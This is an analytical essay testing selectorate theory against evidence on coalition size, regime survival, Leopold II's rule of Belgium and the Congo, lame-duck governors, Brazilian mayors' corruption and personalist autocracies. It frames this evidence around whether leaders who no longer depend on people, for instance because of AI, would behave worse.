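In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) tried to measure coalitions directly. About 1,000 country experts helped them estimate the size and social makeup of the groups supporting some 2,000 regimes in almost 200 countries between 1789 and 2020. A group counted only if it backed the regime and could endanger it by withdrawing its support.

Autocracies had smaller and less diverse coalitions than democracies on average, but their coalitions varied a great deal, and formal institutions explained only part of that variation. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that using institutions as a proxy for coalition size creates considerable measurement error. Such error often makes a real effect look smaller than it is, so the earlier tests may have underestimated the effects the theory predicts. But when a regression also includes a closely related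 factor such as democracy, the error could make the effect look either smaller or larger.

Their data don't measure W exactly, because they cover a regime's supporters rather than a particular leader's. Under a Republican president, a Democrat who would defend the American constitution supports the regime but isn't part of the president's winning coalition. The two groups overlap much more in a military dictatorship, where the regime often consists of little more than the ruling officers.

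The 2003 book claims that leaders last longest when they need a small coalition (W) drawn from a large selectorate (S), as the loyalty norm implies. Ryan Kennedy challenged the evidence for the theory in *Survival and Accountability* (2009). According to the course notes *Selectorate theory*, his article focuses on how leaders' survival varies with W and W/S. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* also argues that flaws in measuring W and W/S put the book's claims about survival in doubt. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because countries get a high W partly by holding contested elections, which also remove leaders. Democratic leaders would therefore have shorter careers even if the loyalty norm didn't exist.

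Regimes show the opposite pattern. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, report that regimes with larger and more diverse coalitions last longer, even when they compare only autocracies or hold the level of democracy constant. The yearly risk of breakdown is about 10 percent for an otherwise average regime with one supporting social group and less than 4 percent for one with ten or more. This is compatible with the book's claim for democracies, where voters can replace a leader without endangering the regime, but harder to reconcile with it for autocracies, where the ruler and the regime often fall together.

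Larger coalitions seem to protect regimes from popular uprisings, but Kiflemariam and Knutsen report no similar effect on military coups or self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally seizes more power. Writers on AI and democracy fear something close to a self-coup, and a broad base of support may protect less against one than the overall survival figures suggest.

These survival results don't show how well regimes treat their people. Knutsen and colleagues found that regimes supported by urban workers expand welfare programmes more than others do, including for people outside that class. That result depends on who the supporters are as well as how many there are.

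### Variation among rulers with small coalitions

Most of these studies compare averages, but the argument about AI also depends on variation. If needing many people makes leaders of different character behave alike, conduct should vary more among leaders who need few. Economic performance fits this prediction. Almeida and Ferreira, cited by Gallagher and Hanson, found that both the best and the worst performers are authoritarian states.

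Growth rates could vary among autocracies because of their rulers' character, but differences in wealth, natural resources and exposure to war could also make them vary, even if all the rulers were equally selfish. Gallagher and Hanson emphasise differences in what ruling coalitions want. Still, if large coalitions limit what leaders can do, we would expect democracies to have good average growth and autocracies to have a wide range of growth rates.

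### From differences between countries to a change within one

The argument about AI concerns what would happen to a country or company if its leader stopped needing people. Comparisons between countries are a poor guide to this. The book's main regressions compared countries in the same region in the same year. Such a comparison might show that Costa Rica had better public health than Nicaragua in 1985, but not what would have happened to Costa Ricans if their president had suddenly needed fewer of them.

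The two countries could differ for reasons much older than their current leaders. Perhaps a society with strong habits of cooperation builds both broad political institutions and good hospitals. Shrinking the coalition might then do less damage than the comparison suggests, at least for a while. The data could also understate the harm of a permanent change, because schools and courts built up over generations of rule by broad coalitions might survive a brief spell under a small one.

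Leaders also change the size of their own coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their claim that leaders do this in response to threats. They used factors such as health, time in office and the economy to estimate each leader's risk, then looked at how institutions changed over the next few years. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did. A ruler who feared an uprising might therefore widen the coalition and build schools at the same time. Coalition size and the number of schools would then rise together even if neither had caused the other.

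One regression in the book does include changes in institutions. It relates economic growth to the change in W/S and to the square of the recent change in W, and residualization did not distort either estimate. If both measures rose from 0 to 1, estimated growth would increase by about 0.6 percentage points a year, which Clarke and Stone treat as no effect. A fall from 1 to 0 would reduce it by about 3.1 points, which they confirm is statistically significant. The difference is suggestive because the argument about AI concerns a loss of dependence. But Clarke and Stone point out that selectorate theory makes no prediction about the effects of regime change. When coalitions shrink this much, a coup or civil conflict is often under way, and either could damage the economy by itself.

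A leader might come to depend on AI instead of people without any such upheaval. A country could keep its election commission, opposition parties and rules of succession while its leader gradually became able to ignore an election result. Both the 2003 and 2022 measures would give that country a high W until the leader ignored a result.

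## Whether coalition size captures what rulers want and whom they need

Some critics of selectorate theory think that even perfect data on coalition size (W) would miss much of what makes rulers behave well or badly. They argue that the identity of a ruler's supporters, their power and their ability to act together can matter more than their number. Rulers also have aims of their own, which may come from ideology, duty, religion or concern for their reputation.

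Premise 1 of the argument about AI is broader than selectorate theory because it concerns *whom* a leader needs, not only how many people. Most of these objections therefore don't refute it, although they mean that a leader's needs are harder to observe. The objection about motives is a more serious challenge to the premise.

### Who belongs to the coalition

In a presidential election, anyone can look up who may vote and how many votes it takes to win. But many autocracies have no working rule for replacing a leader, so Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson doubt in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that the theory's main terms are much use there.

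The theory's defenders can reply that outsiders often know roughly who matters. At the Growth Lab seminar, the theory's founders named the royal family as the people with a say in Saudi Arabia, which holds no elections for its ruler. But the royal family is only the selectorate (S). The winning coalition would be the princes whose desertion could bring down the king, and no rule specifies who they are.

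China is harder still, because specialists disagree even about who belongs to the selectorate. Susan Shirk, who wrote about a Chinese selectorate before Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did, thought that top leaders choose the members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, who exercise some oversight of those leaders. Dali Yang objected that she had neglected retired party elders and the army. Gallagher and Hanson think this dispute shows how much depends on identifying the right people.

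Formal rules can also mislead when they do exist. London appointed Hong Kong's colonial governors and could dismiss them at will, but it also needed Governor David Trench. Wong (2017), in *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes*, describes how the possibility that Trench would resign helped him fend off interference from a new British government in 1970.

W may still exist, and a dictator may have a good idea of who could remove him even if scholars don't. But when nobody can determine W in advance, analysts can easily adjust their estimates afterwards to fit how the ruler behaved.

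### Insiders with power of their own

In the formal model, supporters stay loyal because a new ruler would probably drop them. This fits some courts, such as that of Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, who raised many of his most trusted ministers from obscurity, so they stood to lose their status if he fell. Stalin and Saddam Hussein controlled their intelligence services personally and could find and punish plotters.

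Nikita Khrushchev had no police force of his own. The officials who removed him as Soviet leader in 1964 waited until they were sure they had the support of the KGB and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. Nearly all the top officials had power that didn't come from Khrushchev, and they kept their positions after he fell.

Selectorate theory can explain this if the real Soviet selectorate was a small group of senior party officials, who were hard to replace. That is a reasonable reply, but the 2003 book's measure of S doesn't reflect it, because it gives the top score to any country with an elected legislature, however little the legislature matters. The model also gives every supporter equal weight, although the head of the KGB clearly mattered more than a provincial party secretary.

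The objection fits premise 1 well, since Khrushchev fell because he needed people he couldn't control. It also means a ruler can escape this dependence without reducing the number of insiders. If he takes over the secret police and decides who gets promoted, the same people may keep their titles but no longer be able to stop him.

### When a larger coalition is a weaker check

Removing a dictator is dangerous, and people who try it alone usually fail. A few insiders who trust one another may succeed. A larger and more divided group has more trouble, because each faction fears that another will side with the ruler, and each member would rather someone else took the risk. If this is right, enlarging a coalition could give the ruler more freedom.

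Miguel de la Madrid, president of Mexico in the 1980s, recalled that his power kept growing once the regime admitted new political forces, because the old guard saw that he had other options. In autocracies since 1946, army officers attempted fewer coups against the leader where the ruling party was strong, and party officials attempted fewer where the army was strong. Perhaps each group was waiting for the other to act, or feared that the other would defend the leader. De la Madrid's story also fits the loyalty norm, since the new forces gave him more possible replacements for the old guard.

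Democracies largely avoid this problem. A voter who dislikes the president doesn't need to join a conspiracy, because the election adds up everyone's separate choices. But if a president ignores the result, people must decide whether to strike, protest or disobey orders without knowing how many others will join them. This may be why Kiflemariam and Knutsen found no clear sign that broad coalitions protect regimes against self-coups.

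A small, united coalition can be a strong check on its leader and still want terrible policies. Argentina's military junta replaced President Roberto Viola in 1981, but it was brutal to ordinary Argentines throughout its rule. This objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that larger coalitions receive more public goods.

### Promises that someone can enforce

*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) uses a small game to show why paying supporters may not keep them loyal. A potential rival first decides whether to build a secret organisation, for example by courting army officers. The dictator then decides whether to offer the rival money or favours, and the rival decides whether to rebel.

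If the rival has built nothing, the dictator has no reason to pay, so loyalty earns nothing. If the rival does have an organisation, he rebels when

vO − r > fO

Here O is the value of holding power now and in the future, v is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, r is its cost, and f is the share of O that the rival can take without rebelling. Suppose O is 100, v is 0.5, r is 20 and f is 0.1. Rebelling is then worth 30 and staying quiet is worth 10. The dictator's payment doesn't appear in the condition because the rival keeps it either way.

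Magaloni thinks a ruling party can solve this problem if it controls appointments and its members expect it to last. Members then have a reason to wait for promotion instead of plotting, because the dictator can't easily block their promotion.

The political scientist Milan Svolik described authoritarian power-sharing as agreements to share the spoils of joint rule. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2022) add that a deal shares power only if breaking it would also hurt the ruler. They use selectorate theory's model as an example of "pure spoils transfers", because being in the coalition this year gives a supporter no way to stop the ruler from dropping him next year. They say the same of Saudi Arabia, where citizens receive well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics. But giving a rival the means to enforce a deal is risky for a ruler, because a rival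 with enough troops to defend his share may also have enough to take everything.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues could answer that the supporters in their model don't have to trust the incumbent's promises, because they can desert her in the next round if she stops paying. But this works only if their desertion removes her, and the model assumes that nobody can break its rules.

In real politics, somebody has to enforce the rules for choosing a ruler. An elected president needs millions of votes only as long as enough soldiers, judges and officials would refuse to serve a president who had lost. This objection doesn't refute Premise 1 either, but it does show that W, the size of the winning coalition, depends on people whom a count of voters leaves out.

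### What coalition members want

In the basic model, all members of the selectorate want the same things, so replacing one group of supporters with another of the same size would change nothing. Gallagher and Hanson think East Asia shows otherwise.

The 2003 book's coalition scores imply that the Philippines should have grown considerably faster than Taiwan and South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly. China, Vietnam and North Korea had identical scores for W and S, and these hardly changed. Yet China began to grow rapidly after its 1978 reforms and Vietnam after 1986, while North Korea fell into famine.

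Gallagher and Hanson attribute China's turn to a change in who belonged to the elite and what its members wanted. Deng Xiaoping gradually gave more influence to provincial leaders who gained from reform, and the party judged local officials largely by economic growth and foreign investment. In Vietnam, reformers increased their share of the Central Committee by dividing provinces.

These governments also expanded some public goods while restricting others. Selectorate theory counts both schools and free speech as public goods, and expects leaders to increase or reduce them together. China expanded welfare while restricting politics. Its state-owned companies laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001, and in many of the protests that followed, the authorities paid strikers money they were owed and arrested their leaders.

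Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs later offered a better account in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that an autocrat can provide education and infrastructure but withhold the freedoms that help opponents organise. Gallagher and Hanson agree, but point out that Bueno de Mesquita and Downs explained China's success without mentioning the country's selectorate or winning coalition.

A broader idea of dependence explains more than coalition size does. Richard Doner, Bryan Ritchie and Dan Slater argued that several East Asian rulers faced unrest at home and threats from abroad with few natural resources to pay for their defence. South Korea and Taiwan each had a communist rival that claimed their territory. Their rulers needed a productive economy, and therefore capable workers, whether or not those workers had any say in politics. These cases count against coalition size as the explanation but support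 premise 1.

Rulers' needs still don't fully explain their policies. Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, argue that elites in Mao's China and North Korea also badly wanted development, but chose central planning and nationalised nearly all of the economy. The rival governments had different superpower patrons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ideology. But beliefs about how to become rich seem to have mattered a great deal, and W can't account for them.

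### Rulers' own motives

The founders of selectorate theory point out that even idealists must hold office to achieve anything. This shows that the need to stay in office limits what idealists can do, but not how much.

The 2002 model assumes that affinities between leaders and supporters, including ideological ones, are tiny. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledge that if these affinities were large enough, a leader could win support from people already inclined towards her, whatever policies she offered. A nationalist or religious leader with millions of devoted followers might therefore need a large coalition and still have considerable freedom in choosing policies.

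Motives and incentives are hard to separate because both can often explain the same fact. For example, military dictatorships tend to end sooner than one-party regimes. Magaloni reports Barbara Geddes's explanation that some generals see their political role as temporary and care about keeping the armed forces united. Magaloni assumes instead that all dictators want to stay in power and enrich themselves, and thinks one-party regimes last longer because parties make promises more credible.

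In Hong Kong, supporters seem to have overruled a leader's own wishes. After Britain handed the territory to China in 1997, Hong Kong's first chief executive launched an ambitious public housing programme. He abandoned it within a few years, when the economy was in recession and property companies strongly opposed the programme. These companies were guaranteed access to the committee that chose the chief executive. Wong takes this as evidence that a leader's style of government was not decisive, though the recession makes it hard to be sure.

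The obvious comparison on the other side is between Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines. *Political Virtue and Economic Leadership* describes how both men consolidated power when national institutions were new and weak, and both promised a non-communist path that would win mass support. Marcos also had outside help, as the Philippines became one of the largest recipients of World Bank funds. But his country became "the sick man of Asia", while Singapore became one of the richest in the region. If both rulers had similar freedom, character could explain much of the difference. Whether Lee had that freedom depends on how many supporters he needed to stay in power.

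### Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore

The 2003 book gives Singapore a W of 0.75, one point short of the maximum. It presumably loses that point for party competition, since the People's Action Party (PAP) has governed continuously since independence in 1965. Ratings of democracy are much lower. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Singapore* gives the country −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggested that the higher coalition score might reflect "a breadth of necessary support" for Lee's government that other indicators missed.

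Observers disagree about how broad that support had to be. Truitt (2023) describes a small ruling coalition that keeps power partly through severe limits on speech, the press and assembly. Country Studies likewise finds no institutional restraints on the prime minister and cabinet. By contrast, Project Syndicate's *The Real Singapore Model* credits Lee with using democratic institutions and the rule of law to restrain a predatory elite. *Singapore's Political Economy*, an essay from the government's Civil Service College, also rejects the idea that Singapore is a thinly veiled dictatorship.

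Truitt reports that districts voting for the opposition get worse public services, including less frequent rubbish collection. This counts against his own conclusion, because a government that didn't need votes would have little reason to punish people for how they voted.

Wong notes that if the PAP can't lose, its leader needs the support of only the party's Central Executive Committee, much like a leader in China or Vietnam. If elections matter, the leader needs about 1.2 million of 2.4 million voters. Wong chooses the larger number, partly because Singaporeans seem to accept PAP rule in exchange for capable government. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because it uses the government's good performance as evidence of the large coalition that is supposed to explain that performance.

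His own data give mixed support to the larger number. He compares Singapore with Hong Kong, where he estimates that W rose from fewer than 10 people to about 600 in 1997, while W/S stayed at one half. The table shows average spending as a percentage of GDP:

| | Hong Kong, 1992–96 | Hong Kong, 1997–2001 | Singapore, 1992–96 | Singapore, 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
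| Social welfare | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Health | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Hong Kong's spending rose after its coalition grew, as the theory predicts, and Singapore's did not. But even before 1997, Hong Kong spent a larger share of GDP than Singapore on all three, although its governor supposedly needed the support of fewer than 10 people and Singapore's leader needed more than a million. Spending is only a rough guide to the quality of services, and two places are too few to settle the matter. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think that a huge coalition explains Singapore's success.

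The score of 0.75 doesn't rescue the theory either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues applied the same coding rules to every country, so they didn't invent the score to explain Singapore. But those rules would also give Hong Kong 0.75 after 1997, when a committee of 1,200 people chose its leader. And at the Growth Lab seminar, Bueno de Mesquita treated Lee as a civic-minded autocrat with a small coalition. If researchers can use either description, Singapore can't count against the theory, because they can explain its good government by saying either that Lee needed many people or that he was a good man with a large surplus. To test the theory on Singapore, they would have to settle how many people Lee needed without looking at how well he governed.

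### What a record can still show

The same uncertainty affects what we can learn about Lee from his record. His 31 years as prime minister may show mainly what voters required if he needed the support of more than a million of them, but are better evidence of his own aims if he needed only a party committee. The Country Studies account says that Lee and his associates were highly conscious of being founding fathers and believed they were working for the nation's survival. Such motives could outlast a ruler's need for support, and a record that reflected them would be better evidence of later conduct than premise 1 suggests.

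How much a ruler's own motives matter beyond coalition size depends on whether they also shape conduct when the ruler needs many people's support. The East Asian cases can't show this, because they mostly concern rulers who had small coalitions and therefore, according to selectorate theory, room to follow their own ideas. Such motives also can't be counted on to last. *The Lee Kuan Yew Conundrum*, which admires Singapore's results, concedes that few benevolent dictatorships have stayed benevolent for long. And a record that reflects one person's motives is weak evidence of how that person's successor will act.

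The objections about insiders and enforcement make it harder to tell when a record has gone out of date, because a ruler can take control of appointments, the police or the courts one step at a time. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that power is gradually concentrating in individual leaders across different types of regime, and that fixed labels such as "democracy" hide this. Observers could therefore keep trusting a record of restraint after the people who enforced that restraint have lost the power to do so.

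## How the same leader behaves when dependence changes

An ideal test of premise 1 would change how many people a ruler depended on and keep everything else the same, including the ruler. Nobody can run that experiment, but rough versions of it have occurred. One king ruled two countries at once and depended on far more people in one than in the other. Many elected politicians reach a last term in which they no longer need voters, and some dictators gradually get rid of the colleagues who could have stopped them.

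### Leopold II's two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal property, not as a Belgian colony. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a "nearly-perfect natural experiment" because the two countries had the same ruler at the same time. Very few people have led two countries, and others who did, such as Chiang Kai-shek in China and Taiwan, led them one after the other.

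In Belgium, Leopold inherited a constitutional monarchy. He had real power and twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he had to work with an elected parliament, which he openly regretted. By Bueno de Mesquita's account, he was an excellent king. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a huge programme of road and railway building to relieve unemployment. Three years later he supported a law that banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to a twelve-hour day.

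Leopold's winning coalition in the Congo was the Force Publique, a private army that at its peak had fewer than 20,000 mostly African employees and 400 European officers, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Leopold set rubber quotas and paid the force low salaries plus commissions on the rubber it delivered. Its men beat, maimed and killed people who fell short. They also earned rewards for killing rebels and cut off hands as proof, so they soon began mutilating people who had not rebelled. Leopold built roads only where they helped to move rubber, and he sent almost no goods to the Congo except weapons. As many as ten million people may have died, though this figure is very uncertain.

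The contrast fits selectorate theory well. The commissions were private goods for a small coalition, while Belgium got railways and labour laws. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that the real Leopold was the murderous ruler of the Congo, because he had inherited Belgium's institutions but was free to choose the Congo's.

Selectorate theory explains Leopold's conduct in Belgium less well than this suggests. When he came to the throne, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, and Belgium didn't extend the vote to all adult men until 1893. Most of the workers who gained from the reforms of 1873 and 1889 therefore had no say in choosing the government. The reforms may have come about because the government feared unrest, or because Leopold wanted to help. Barbara Emerson, a biographer who was generally hostile to him, thought that throughout his life he favoured relieving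 misery, in "a spirit of benevolent paternalism". If she was right, he may have cared about Belgians but not about the Congolese, and might have kept treating Belgians fairly well even if he had stopped needing them.

Racism is the obvious alternative explanation for the difference. Bueno de Mesquita answers it by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the same country in 1965 and ruled it for 32 years. Mobutu was the same race as his subjects, but like Leopold he relied on a small coalition, stole on a vast scale and had many people killed. This shows that a ruler doesn't have to be racist to plunder the Congo, but racism may still have affected how Leopold ruled. Bueno de Mesquita holds Leopold responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands, a large gap given that their coalitions were supposedly similar.

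The change of government in 1908 is a better test. International outrage forced Leopold to hand the Congo to the Belgian state, whose rule was still poor but much less murderous. Belgian officials were just as far away as Leopold had been, and there is little reason to think they were free of his prejudices. However, the scandal had drawn the world's attention to the Congo, so his successors had more to fear from exposure.

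Leopold's two countries differed in other ways too. He never set foot in the Congo, so he never had to face the people he was exploiting. Rising world demand for rubber also made forced labour there extremely profitable, and he had no similar temptation in Belgium.

The Congo also shows that dependence doesn't always protect people. Leopold could get no rubber without Congolese workers, but the Force Publique could make them work. A ruler's need for labour restrains him only if the workers can refuse, or if the job requires health, skill or goodwill that he can't get by force. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for support that people can withhold, but much less so for forced labour.

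### Politicians who cannot run again

Term limits provide a less dramatic test with far more cases. A governor in her last permitted term (a *lame duck*) has the same powers as a governor who can run again, but no longer needs to win the next election. Most studies of term limits compare different people in the same office, so they must account for the possibility that lame ducks are a different sort of politician.

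In *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (1995), Besley and Case studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. They found that taxes and spending changed when a governor could not run again, but only if the governor was a Democrat. In the 1993 working paper, they also reported effects on minimum wages and workers' compensation. They also found that the Democratic party seemed to do worse at the polls after a lame-duck Democrat governed. A party therefore has a reason to restrain a governor who cannot run again.

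When Besley and Case later extended their data to the mid-1990s, the effect of term limits had faded. Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Rose offered an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), using 14 states that had switched from allowing governors one term to allowing them two. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is not the Bueno de Mesquita who helped develop selectorate theory.)

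This switch made it possible to separate incentives from competence. Some first-term governors could run again and others could not, but none had yet won re-election, so differences between the two groups should reflect incentives. Second-term governors in these states could not run again, but voters had already chosen to keep them. Differences between them and first-term governors who could not run again should therefore reflect competence, which includes natural ability and experience in the job.

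The table shows how each group differed from first-term lame ducks between 1950 and 2000, after adjusting for differences between states and years:

| | First-term governors who could run again (incentives) | Re-elected governors who could not (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | about 5% lower | about 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | about 4% lower | about 3% lower |
| State's cost of borrowing | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
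| Yearly economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher, not significant |

The two effects are about the same size, which explains why the earlier result faded. In the 1950s most lame ducks were in their first term. As states relaxed their limits, more and more lame ducks had won re-election, and their greater competence made up for their weaker incentives. Alt and colleagues also compared states with two-term limits to states with none. Taxes and borrowing costs were higher under lame ducks, but the differences in spending and growth were too small to distinguish from chance.

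The spending figures are awkward evidence for selectorate theory, which expects leaders who need many supporters to spend more. Alt and colleagues instead treat low spending as good performance, because voters tend to punish governors who let budgets grow quickly. The growth and borrowing figures are easier to interpret. An extra 0.66 percentage points of growth is about a quarter of the average rate in these states, which is a lot for a governor to achieve by trying harder.

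Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a politician with less to gain from re-election will choose policies closer to her own preferences, which could be better or worse than what voters wanted. Lame ducks therefore don't necessarily become lazy or selfish. Research on retiring members of the US Congress gives their argument some support. Alt and colleagues cite two studies in which retiring members voted less often but showed no clear change in how they voted, and three in which they voted more in line with their own views.

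### Theft by Brazilian mayors

Corruption is a clearer sign of bad conduct than high taxes. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, measured it in Brazil, where mayors can serve two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began sending auditors to inspect the accounts of municipalities chosen by public lottery. Ferraz and Finan used the reports on 476 municipalities to estimate how much of the audited money had gone to fake purchases, rigged contracts and inflated prices. In the municipality of Itapetinga, for example, the government invited bids to supply school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

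Auditors linked 5.5 percent of federal money to corruption under first-term mayors, who could run again, and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors, who could not. After adjusting for differences between the mayors and their municipalities, Ferraz and Finan estimated that first-term mayors stole 27 percent less. A typical municipality received about $2 million from the federal government, and a second-term mayor took about $55,000 more of it than a first-term mayor did.

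Second-term mayors have all won re-election, so they might be more corrupt because they are better politicians, and perhaps better at stealing. To check this, Ferraz and Finan compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win a second term, and found much the same difference in corruption. The result also held when they compared places where the previous mayor had barely won re-election with places where he had barely lost. They couldn't entirely rule out that mayors learn to steal with practice, but second-term mayors were still more corrupt than first-term mayors with equal political experience.

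The prospect of re-election made almost no difference to corruption in places that had local media or a public prosecutor. Where there were no local media, it reduced corruption by 9 percentage points. This is a little surprising, since voters without local news should find it harder to notice theft and punish it. The most likely explanation is that journalists and prosecutors can deter a mayor whether or not he needs votes. More than four in five of the municipalities had local media, so the average effect was modest even though the effect was large in a minority of places.

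All these politicians had lost only part of their dependence on others. A lame-duck governor still needs the legislature to pass a budget, and a court can still convict her if she steals. Many also hope for another job. Among the Brazilian mayors in their second term, 12 percent regained the office in 2008 after sitting out a term, and 9 percent ran for higher office. Ferraz and Finan point out that such ambitions would make their study understate the effect of needing votes.

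### Autocrats who free themselves from colleagues

An autocrat has no fixed last term, but he often needs the support of fewer people over time. Bueno de Mesquita notes that autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power in their first couple of years and less likely afterwards. A new autocrat therefore has a reason to govern like a democratic leader until he is secure.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give survival figures that fit this pattern. Among leaders with small coalitions, those who combined peace with fast economic growth had an even chance of lasting five years. Those with large black markets, which the theory treats as a source of private goods, had an even chance of lasting four. But the first group had a one in ten chance of lasting 13.5 years, while the second had the same chance of lasting 19. Good policy seems to help autocrats early on, and cronyism seems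 to help them later. However, these figures compare different leaders, and those who last 19 years may have advantages unrelated to their policies.

*The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat* (Nyrup, 2020) comes closer to an ideal test because it follows individual autocrats over time. Nyrup distinguishes constraints from inside the regime, such as a strong ruling elite, from constraints outside it, such as organised civil society. He finds that economic results under the same dictator are better when the dictator faces more constraints, but infant mortality and primary schooling improve only with constraints from outside. A ruler who has to satisfy his ministers may therefore manage the economy better without doing much more for the poor.

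Following one ruler removes differences in personality, but it doesn't show what causes what. An economic crisis might frighten a dictator into purging his ministers, so the crisis would come before the purge. Nyrup also studied Kyrgyzstan after the Tulip Revolution of 2005. He used data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without the uprising, and concluded that it led the government to spend more on health and education even though the country did not become a democracy. The uprising also brought in a new president, so this case can't separate the effect of public pressure from that of a different leader.

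Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, examined whether countries grow more slowly when power is concentrated in one person or a small elite. They call such governments, including Mobutu's Zaire, *personalist* autocracies. In *institutionalised* autocracies, such as Mexico under the PRI, a party or other organisation limits the ruler. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. One extra percentage point of annual growth, sustained for fifty years, would make a country 64 percent richer than it would otherwise be.

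These averages could reflect long-standing differences between countries, so Blattman and colleagues also looked at what happened within a country when its type of government changed. They adjusted for the country's income over the previous four years, because political upheavals often follow economic trouble. Their preferred kind of measure was designed for autocracies and tracks how far a ruler has escaped the control of the party and the army. On this measure, a move from democracy to personalist rule was associated with a loss of about 1 percent of GDP in the first year. Many of these changes also brought in a new leader, but accounting for that made little difference to the result.

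Whether personalist regimes grow more slowly depends heavily on which rulers count as personalist. Blattman and colleagues tried six measures and found clear evidence of slower growth with only two. The measures often classify the same regime differently, even Mao's China. But whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones accounted for the difference. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, using data back to 1789, likewise finds that single-party autocracies grow faster than personalist regimes and monarchies.

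Slower growth under personalist rule may have causes other than greed. With one of the two measures, Blattman and colleagues found lower school enrolment and higher child mortality, as selectorate theory would predict. With the other, they found less private investment, perhaps because owners feared the ruler would seize their property. They also suggest that personalist rulers make worse decisions because they promote loyal people over competent ones and frightened subordinates hide bad news from them. A ruler could therefore govern worse once he no longer depends on his colleagues, even if he means as well as before.

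### How much conduct changes

When politicians no longer need to win the next election but still face other constraints, most of their conduct stays the same. American governors' budgets changed by a few percent. In Brazil, corruption under mayors who could run again was about three-quarters as high as under mayors who could not, so most of the corruption had little to do with whether a mayor needed votes. Lame-duck governors also leave office when their terms end, which matters much more than their tax rates.

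This stability could come from the politicians' own standards or from the people who could still punish them. The Brazilian results suggest that the threat of punishment matters a great deal, at least for theft. In places without local media, losing the prospect of re-election increased corruption by more than the average level of corruption in the whole sample. These places may differ in other ways, but this is the best evidence from the term-limit studies that losing several constraints together does much more damage than losing one. If so, the small average effects probably understate what would happen if a leader stopped needing voters, officials and courts at once.

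Leopold's conduct differed far more between Belgium and the Congo than any governor's did between terms, and in the Congo no parliament, court or electorate stood in his way. His case differs from the governors' in more than degree, because he treated two peoples differently at the same time and never stopped needing the Belgians. His record in the Congo is strong evidence of what he was willing to do to people who had no power over him, but weaker evidence of how he would have treated the Belgians if they had lost their power over him.

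## When good conduct reveals character and when it does not

According to premise 1, conduct depends mainly on whom a leader needs. A good record therefore reveals less about a leader's character the more often a self-serving leader would have behaved just as well as a public-spirited one.

These leaders differ in *character*, meaning what each would do if no one could reward or punish them for it. Economists call this the leader's *type*.

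### Discipline and selection

Politicians are accountable to voters if they are supposed to act on the voters' behalf and the voters can reward or punish them for how they do it. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012, first published in 1999) gives this definition and notes that chief executives are accountable to their boards in the same way. Voters can use their power to *discipline* politicians, who will behave better if they fear losing office. They can also use it for *selection*, by keeping politicians who seem to have good character and replacing the others.

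If voters could no longer remove a leader, the fear of losing office would immediately stop restraining that leader. The benefits of having chosen someone of good character could last longer, because that person would still want to behave well.

Voters can punish bad conduct and select better politicians with the same vote if some politicians need incentives to behave well and others don't. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, note that some readers take Fearon to have argued that elections can't do both. Voters who care only about the future will pick whichever candidate they expect to do better, so they have no reason to punish past conduct for its own sake. But when politicians differ in whether they need incentives, bad conduct gives these voters a reason to expect more of it, so they punish it by choosing the candidate they expect to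 do better.

Discipline still makes selection harder. Besley, in *Paying Politicians*, shows why with a model in which politicians can serve two terms. Some want what voters want. Others gain privately, perhaps through a bribe, from doing something else. In their last term these self-serving politicians always take the private gain. In their first term they behave well if

r ≤ β(μ + E)

Here r is the private gain available to a politician now, E is the value of another term in office, μ is the average private gain the politician can expect during that term, and β is the weight the politician puts on the future. Raising politicians' pay increases E, so more of the self-serving politicians behave well to win re-election. Voters get better conduct, but they learn less from it about a politician's character.

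Suppose half of politicians are public-spirited and always behave well. If 30 percent of the self-serving ones imitate them, a politician who behaved well in her first term has a 77 percent chance of being public-spirited. If 90 percent imitate them, the chance is only 53 percent.

Average conduct can improve while some politicians behave worse. If 30 percent of self-serving politicians imitate good ones in their first term, 65 percent of all first-term politicians behave well and win re-election. The imitators stop pretending in their second term, but 77 percent of the re-elected group still behave well because voters have removed most of the self-serving politicians.

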